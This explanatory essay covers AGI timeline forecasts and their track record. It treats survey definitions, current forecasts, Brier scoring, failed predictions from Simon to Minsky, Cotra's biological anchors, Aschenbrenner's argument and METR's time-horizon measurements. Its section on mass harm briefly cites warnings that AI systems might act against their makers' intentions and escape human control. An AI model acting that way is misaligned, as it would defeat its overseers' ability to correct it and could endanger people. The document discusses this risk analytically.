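# Predictions of imminent AGI, mass job loss, war and catastrophe: their evidence and their record

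## What is being predicted, by whom and for when?

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern when machines will match people at intellectual work and how that will affect jobs, peace between states and human safety. Researchers have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s. Some recent forecasts give dates only a few years away. In November 2026, a well-known forecasting group expected AI to overtake human AI researchers during 2027. That year, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, expected human-level AI within about three years. Other informed people still expect it around the middle of the century.

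Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because this definition depends on AI's effects, AGI could exist for years without being transformative if few firms adopted it. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a milestone used in surveys of AI researchers, arrives when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and should give a probability for each date. People with short timelines think AGI has at least a 50% chance of arriving within about five years.

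### Four predictions

Public debate often groups four predictions together: AGI arrives within a few years, it quickly replaces workers, the race to build it leads to war, and it kills or disempowers people on a large scale. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines these themes in a single dated scenario. A forecast needs separate evidence for each causal link that a story could simply assume.

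A machine that can do an accountant's work will leave accountants unemployed only if employers buy it for less than an accountant's salary, clients and regulators accept it, and the accountants can't find other work. A forecast that readers debated on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, treats ability and adoption separately. It gives a 25% chance of AGI (AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs) by 2027. Its central scenario then allows up to ten more years before AI is doing half of those jobs.

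Predictions of war depend on assumptions about governments. Leaders would have to believe that a lead in AI brings lasting military dominance, that a rival is about to get it, and that sabotage or attack would work better than copying the technology or negotiating. Even the size of the lead is uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think China could probably steal the recipe for training an automated AI researcher, and maybe the trained model too. Such a theft would shorten the lead and might provoke retaliation.

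Mass harm requires either that someone uses AI to kill on a large scale and defences fail, or that AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can stop them. The recent warnings are grave and mostly come without numbers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects the abilities of its systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), but a person could as easily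 hold that policy view at a 5% risk of catastrophe as at 50%.

Job loss and mass harm don't depend on AGI. Translation software can put translators out of work, and a system well short of AGI might help someone make a pathogen. But when a forecast does depend on AGI, its probability is the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance that AGI would lead to the predicted outcome. Someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and a 40% chance that AGI would push unemployment above 15% within three years, should give the whole sequence a 20% chance.

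### The communities behind the forecasts

Much of the work on AI timelines came out of two overlapping communities. The rationalist community grew up in the late 2000s around LessWrong, a website founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members try to reason more accurately, state their beliefs as probabilities and often bet on them, and Yudkowsky's warnings about superhuman AI were part of its culture from the start. Effective altruism took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, among people who wanted to work out where money and careers do the most good. Timelines affect practical decisions in both communities. If AGI is three years away, a student who hopes to make it safer should perhaps start work now, and a foundation should spend its money soon. If it is forty years away, long training and slow research look better. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the effective altruist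 careers organisation 80,000 Hours, covers five groups of experts. All five had shortened their estimates, but the review treats none of their forecasts as especially reliable. Members of the two communities also disagree about timelines, and *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a post on LessWrong, argues against the short dates.

### How a definition moves a date

AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the same communities, surveyed AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. In its question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), it told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Half of those who got the question named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

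The survey also had a question on the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could take over every occupation. The 50% date for this was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. The gap is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, attributes the later date to the time that economic deployment takes. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since the question was about occupations that machines could fully automate, whether or not employers chose to. Perhaps respondents think of surgeons and judges when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". News reports can cite either date, and AI Impacts' *How should we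 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* includes evidence that the HLMI date has circulated far more widely. Its author prefers a single estimate that pools both questions, in which the median researcher gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### The current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, gives the shortest timelines with precise definitions. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In August the member with the shortest timelines, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. The whole team now expects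 one in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

Company leaders use looser terms. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in October 2025 of a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to a TechCrunch headline on the page of a Metaculus forecasting question (Anthony, 2020).

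Metaculus combines the probabilities its users submit. Its question about the "first general AI system" has detailed criteria, and Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces some of them. The criteria include a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine. They also include a robotics requirement, so a system that could do all office work might still not qualify. A copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows a date of September 2032.

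The longest-range numerical forecasts come from researchers and from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's strict definition of AGI, which requires a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are prominent sceptics, give no date for AGI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect the economic transformation to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly.

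| Forecaster | When made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project: Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, as reported by Kanchwala | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
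| Sam Altman, via TechCrunch | Oct 2025 | "Legitimate AI researcher" | By 2028 |
| Metaculus, copy by Longterm Wiki | Mar 2026 | General AI, with conversation and robotics tests | Sept 2032 |
| Manifold | Apr 2026 | The Metaculus criteria | 2036 (average) |
| Superforecasters: Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, strict definition | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts: Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, strict definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
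| AI researchers: AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Apr 2025 | Economic transformation | Decades |

The researchers' answers are the oldest figures in the table, but newer survey answers also look outdated. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

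Definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires at least as much ability as the expert panel's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median is more than twenty years later. Some of this gap comes from the panel's extra conditions, which include a limit on cost and a requirement that most panellists agree AGI exists. Some may come from the months between the two forecasts. The rest looks like real disagreement about the world. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

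### Reading a forecast

The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It often differs from the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. The Manifold figure of 2036 is an average, and a few very distant dates can pull an average well past the median.

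This confusion has affected the debate over *AI 2027*. When the scenario came out, its authors' most likely year for the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, was 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his co-authors' medians were as late as the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with new medians, which overstated how much later the team's forecasts had become, as the group complained in a post that Longterm Wiki has preserved.

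A forecast should also come with an interval. On the Metaculus page that Anthony opened, the median forecast for general AI in October 2025 was June 2033. The middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045, a range of almost seventeen years that quoting only "2033" leaves out.

The expert panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that the median implies gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same adjustment gives 20% by 2039, and the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because each median comes from a separate question, but they show that the panel is more doubtful than the 2050 median suggests.

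### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about a fifth occur. Calibration alone rewards caution, since a person who always quotes the historical average can be well calibrated and tell nobody anything new. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcomes:

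B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of five events and one of them happens, the four that don't happen add 0.2² = 0.04 each, the one that does adds 0.8² = 0.64, and the average is 0.16. An enthusiast who gave each event 90% would score 0.65. A sceptic who gave each event 0% would score 0.20, worse than the first forecaster despite being right four times out of five.

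A 20% forecast for AGI in 2027 is not refuted if 2027 passes without AGI, because the forecaster gave that outcome an 80% chance. The outcome would still slightly favour a rival who had forecast 2%, and so gave it a 98% chance. An observer who had trusted the two equally should then split their trust about 45% to the forecaster and 55% to the rival. If the forecaster had said 90%, the split would be about 9 to 91. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) put a 25% chance on general AI by 10 October 2026. The date passed without it, and on its own that counts only slightly against the site's users.

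A run of such misses is stronger evidence against a forecaster than a single one. Suppose someone says every January that the event has a 20% chance of happening that year. If those forecasts are right, the chance of ten years in a row without it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For fourteen years the chance is below 5%, and the forecaster should explain the misses.

Nearer milestones can be scored without waiting fourteen years. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues now read an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace as implying that speedup. If the estimate holds, the model badly underestimated how fast progress would accelerate.

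How forecasters revise their dates is also evidence. A forecaster who can foresee choosing a later date next year should choose it now, so an honest forecaster's median should sometimes move earlier and sometimes later. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. He is predicting when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The Metaculus median for general AI moved later during 2025, from April 2030 to June 2033, and then moved slightly earlier. Neither change is suspicious in itself, but a median that stayed five years away for two decades would be.

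None of these tests works on a forecast whose terms are undefined. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his old predictions, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich never defines AGI in this year's boldest prediction, so he can decide a year later what counts as a hit.

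## Has human-level AI always been predicted for the near future?

Several founders of AI research expected machines to match people within a few decades, and every date they gave has passed without this happening. But most early researchers published no date, and some older forecasts are for dates still in the future. Sceptics often cite the failed forecasts against today's short timelines, though pessimists about AI progress have made mistakes too.

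### What the founders wrote

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics, gave a talk written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics valued; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk, including Simon's warning that successful programs of the kind he had in mind "are still very few". The chess prediction came true forty years later, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

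In his 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. That judgment makes sense only if the direction of a forecast matters far more than its date. Anyone who had planned for a computer champion by 1967 would have been thirty years early.

Simon's most quoted forecast, from a 1960 essay, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But even if machines were better at every job,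 people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. Simon may well have meant the forecast literally, in which case it had failed by 1980.

In the essay's economic forecast, Simon expected that people in 1985 would work mainly in jobs that still required flexible problem solving, senses and hands. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that his economic predictions "hold up remarkably well", unlike his better-known ones about AI research.

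The British mathematician I. J. Good gave several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) chose 1978, at a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and educating the second until it could design its own successor. By 1965 he was claiming only that an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was more likely than not to arrive before 2000. In 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 estimate.

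Good predicted the technology much more accurately than the dates. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading systems today are large artificial neural networks. In 1962 he had also written that, if he was wrong, machines might only become "fantastically useful for information retrieval" and able to translate languages and write mostly uninspired poetry.

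Marvin Minsky, another of the field's pioneers, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he made a more definite forecast, that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, that forecast failed in 1997. The most famous forecast attributed to him probably shouldn't count against him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and later said the quotation was made up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, whose author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and thought that a robot barely able to travel down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months.

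### Was the whole field overconfident?

The surviving evidence suggests that Simon, Good and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% only after more than 50 years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky and his fellow pioneer John McCarthy argued for optimism at a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

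The best-known pessimist was James Lighthill, an applied mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council asked for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) printed his survey with replies from AI researchers and others. Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion": as a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows far faster, and soon no computer can search them all. He found that programs succeeded only where their designers had built in detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject, and that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

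Some scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He replied that it might be wise to compare past predictions with performance. Sceptics still make this argument, and his doubts about general intelligence proved right for the rest of the century. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000. He was less accurate about particular skills. He thought machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but banks were using it on cheques by the late 1990s. He also saw poor prospects for commercially valuable translation software.

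Researchers became cautious in the 1970s. When investment returned in the early 1980s, it went mostly to "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was about products like this, and hardly at all about human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where they warned each other about inflated expectations.

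Muehlhauser therefore responds to the view that AI was always overhyped by arguing that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts exaggerate even that. He thinks he might well have believed the hype himself after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits this is a guess made with hindsight. Still, good objections were available at the time. Muehlhauser finds the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of the period's methods largely correct, and AI researchers barely answered it.

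### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that the human brain performs ten trillion calculations a second, and he expected supercomputers to match it by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, and graphics cards for home computers passed it in the late 2010s, but human-level intelligence did not arrive with either.

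The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The forecast has three years left, and the result may depend on the test's rules, since a machine that can fool a casual judge for five minutes might not fool an expert for two hours.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has long given 2028 as his median forecast for AGI, according to Fortune (2025). In 2011 he thought the most likely year was 2025, which has now passed, but his median date is still ahead. His forecast has since become clearer, and perhaps weaker. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now gives even odds by 2028 to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full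 AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. If only minimal AGI exists at the end of 2028, Legg could fairly claim that his forecast was right, though anyone who remembers it as "human-level AI by 2028" could reasonably object.

### Is it always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year they considered 50% likely if they gave one. Of the 62 predictions the paper counts as expert, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had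 already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that recent forecasts looked just like the failed ones.

Part of this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the count with people sorted by occupation:

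| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The clustering remained, but it is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future, which looks like a selection effect. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, which has 65 predictions after duplicates, surveys and some biased entries were removed. The public statements in it tend to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, as one would expect if people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser traces about 70% of it to the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews from 2011–2012.

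The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed by 2012. Forecasters could also keep predicting the same wait without being biased. Suppose AGI had a 3% chance of arriving each year, regardless of what had happened before. The median wait would then be about 23 years in 1960, in 1990 and today, and an honest forecaster would give that figure each time. There would still be a 12% chance of seventy years passing without AGI (0.97⁷⁰). The steady distance does suggest that forecasters had little information about how close AGI was.

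Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they compared the predicted year with the year in which the forecaster could expect to die. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of it. The life expectancies were crude. *AI timeline predictions*, a LessWrong post on the data, assumes everyone lives to 80, or to their current age if they are already older. But AI Impacts reached the same conclusion with a different test. It found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait, whereas younger people would predict longer waits if the law were true.

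### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because forecasts about them failed for years and then partly came true. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Five years later, some volunteers around Phoenix were riding in the company's cars, usually with an employee at the wheel. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but 2020 ended without any. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area. By April 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, was reporting more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities, and the service has grown since.

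Self-driving cars arrived about three years later than Brin predicted if service in one city counts, and the delay is longer if "ordinary people" means most people. Waymo's cars run only in areas the company has chosen, and most of the world has no such service. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is hard to judge for a similar reason, because a machine may be able to do the main task of a job long before it takes over the job.

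Driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020, after forecasts that they would open sooner had failed. Someone who predicted every January, because of those failures, that the taxis would not open that year would have been right in 2018 and 2019 and wrong in 2020. To foresee the change, they would have needed evidence about the cars, such as how far they drove between human interventions, which the failed forecasts could not provide.

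### What follows from past failure

The argument "earlier predictions failed, so this one will" confuses an unreliable prediction with a false one. If experts announced human-level AI just as readily when it was far off as when it was close, their announcements are poor evidence, and an observer should largely ignore them. The observer should then rely on the other evidence, without treating AGI as less likely than if the experts had said nothing.

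Failed forecasts of AGI are also weaker evidence than their number makes them seem. Any forecast that comes due before AGI first arrives must fail, so every forecast due by now would have failed even if AGI were to arrive next year.

The seventy years without AGI since the field's founding conference in 1956 give a rough base rate. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After n trials without a success, it gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) for at least one success in the next m. If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives AGI a 1.4% chance of arriving next year (1/72), about 5% by the end of 2030 (4/75) and 12% within ten years (10/81). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) develops a more careful version of this approach. With a base rate this low, a forecast of AGI by 2030 needs strong additional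 evidence.

However, the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. The field had few researchers and little computing power for most of those seventy years. If research effort is a better measure than years, and the next ten years bring as much of it as the previous seventy, then m equals n and the rule gives close to 50%. The base rate is strong evidence against AGI soon only if a year of research in 1965 counts for as much as a year now.

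The evidence behind the forecasts has changed too. Simon extrapolated from a handful of programs. Armstrong and Sotala explain that experts judge well when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, and timeline forecasters in 2012 had almost no feedback. Today's forecasters can check their expectations against new models every few months. People are also fairly good at predicting progress that comes from what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", meaning hard work and money, but very bad at predicting progress that needs new insights. The failures of past forecasters who were waiting for unknown insights are therefore less relevant if AI now improves mainly through larger computers and more engineering, but they are still a fair warning if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had.

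Rapid recent progress isn't enough to support a forecast, though. In 1961, Minsky told the panel that the IBM 704 computer was solving problems ten times harder than it had two or three years before. He doubted that the same machine, with more memory, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A 2015 smartphone was almost three million times faster than the 704 and had no such intelligence. The trend Minsky cited was real, but it covered a few years and a narrow set of problems.

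## What is the argument from trends?

Minsky had two or three years of progress on one computer to go on. Forecasters today have more than a decade of figures on the computing power that companies use to train AI, and several years of tests of what the trained systems can do. Many of them argue in four steps:

1. The inputs to AI, mainly computing power and research, grow at a steady exponential rate.
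2. Capability rises predictably as the inputs grow.
3. Both trends will continue for some years.
4. Some point on the capability trend amounts to AGI, and at the current pace it is close.

Researchers can measure how fast the inputs to AI are growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI progress, estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that newly added computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

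The link from inputs to capability is harder to pin down. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text, L, falls smoothly with C, the computing power used to train it:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%. But forecasters can't tell from this formula what a model with 11% less error will be able to do, so they need separate tests of ability. Those who argue from trends also assume that the trends will continue, which is reasonable after so many years, and that some point on them amounts to AGI, for which there is much less evidence.

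### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast from computing power. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when somebody will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she estimated it from biology.

Her lowest anchor is a human lifetime. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has performed about 10²⁴ by the age of 32. Her highest anchor is all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The two differ by a factor of a hundred thousand trillion.

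She put about two-thirds of her weight on three anchors in between. These assume an artificial neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, trained with the methods of 2020. The computation needed for training then depends on the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for roughly how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Training takes fairly little computation if feedback comes within seconds, and vastly more if feedback takes months. A sixth anchor used the amount of information in the human genome.

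Cotra then projected three trends: computing gets cheaper, companies spend more on their largest training runs (she assumed $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years up to a ceiling), and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Her median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The parameter for algorithmic progress proved most clearly wrong. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, halving every 30 months cuts the computation by a factor of 4, while halving every 8 months cuts it by a factor of about 180.

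Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in 2021. He argued that a machine that works differently from a brain may need a very different amount of computation, and that Moravec's forecasts had rested on the same kind of comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about twenty times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, and GPT-4 was not transformative, which gives his objection some support. However, Cotra had given that anchor only 5% of her weight, and a range as wide as hers is difficult to refute.

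### Aschenbrenner's factors of ten

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument without using biology. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he compared each AI model with the one before it. He wrote that GPT-2 (2019) was about as able as a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) was like a smart high-school student. He then counted the factors of ten that separated them.

Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about threefold each year, and that more efficient algorithms added another threefold gain. Together they increased "effective compute" about tenfold a year. He expected it to grow between a thousandfold and a millionfold in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 100,000-fold, roughly the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that stop a model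 from using the ability it already has. For example, a chatbot that has to answer at once might do far better if it could think first, use a computer and work on a project for days. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Anyone can check Aschenbrenner's figures for computing power and algorithms, but the school ages he assigns to models are harder to check. GPT-4 did well in exams that most adults would fail and made mistakes that a child would not, so it had no definite age. Even if it had been equivalent to a high-school student, five more factors of ten might produce only a very good high-school student, not a researcher. Unhobbling is also hard to count in factors of ten, although Aschenbrenner was right to expect a lot from it. Three months after his essay, OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before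 answering.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures their ability by how long the tasks they can complete take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them, collecting more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. They then gave the tasks to 13 AI models released since 2019 and recorded how often each succeeded.

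For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t₅₀ = 2^(α/β). At 80% success the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon:

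t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes.

People often misread this number. METR ignores the AI's own time, so the number doesn't measure how long the AI works. Models also tend to succeed every time or fail every time on a given task, so the number doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each 50-minute task. METR runs each model several times on each task, and Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, when the standard curve would predict about 60%. Running a model again after a failure therefore often won't help.

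The 80% horizon also needs careful interpretation because it is not an independent measurement. As METR (2026) explained in January, it comes from a fitted curve with only two parameters. If a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can go down.

### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and perhaps faster since 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. The trend got steeper again after METR revised its tasks in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revision, puts the doubling time at four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. By November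 2026 it was about 3.6 months.

Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". But all of these estimates show a faster pace since 2024.

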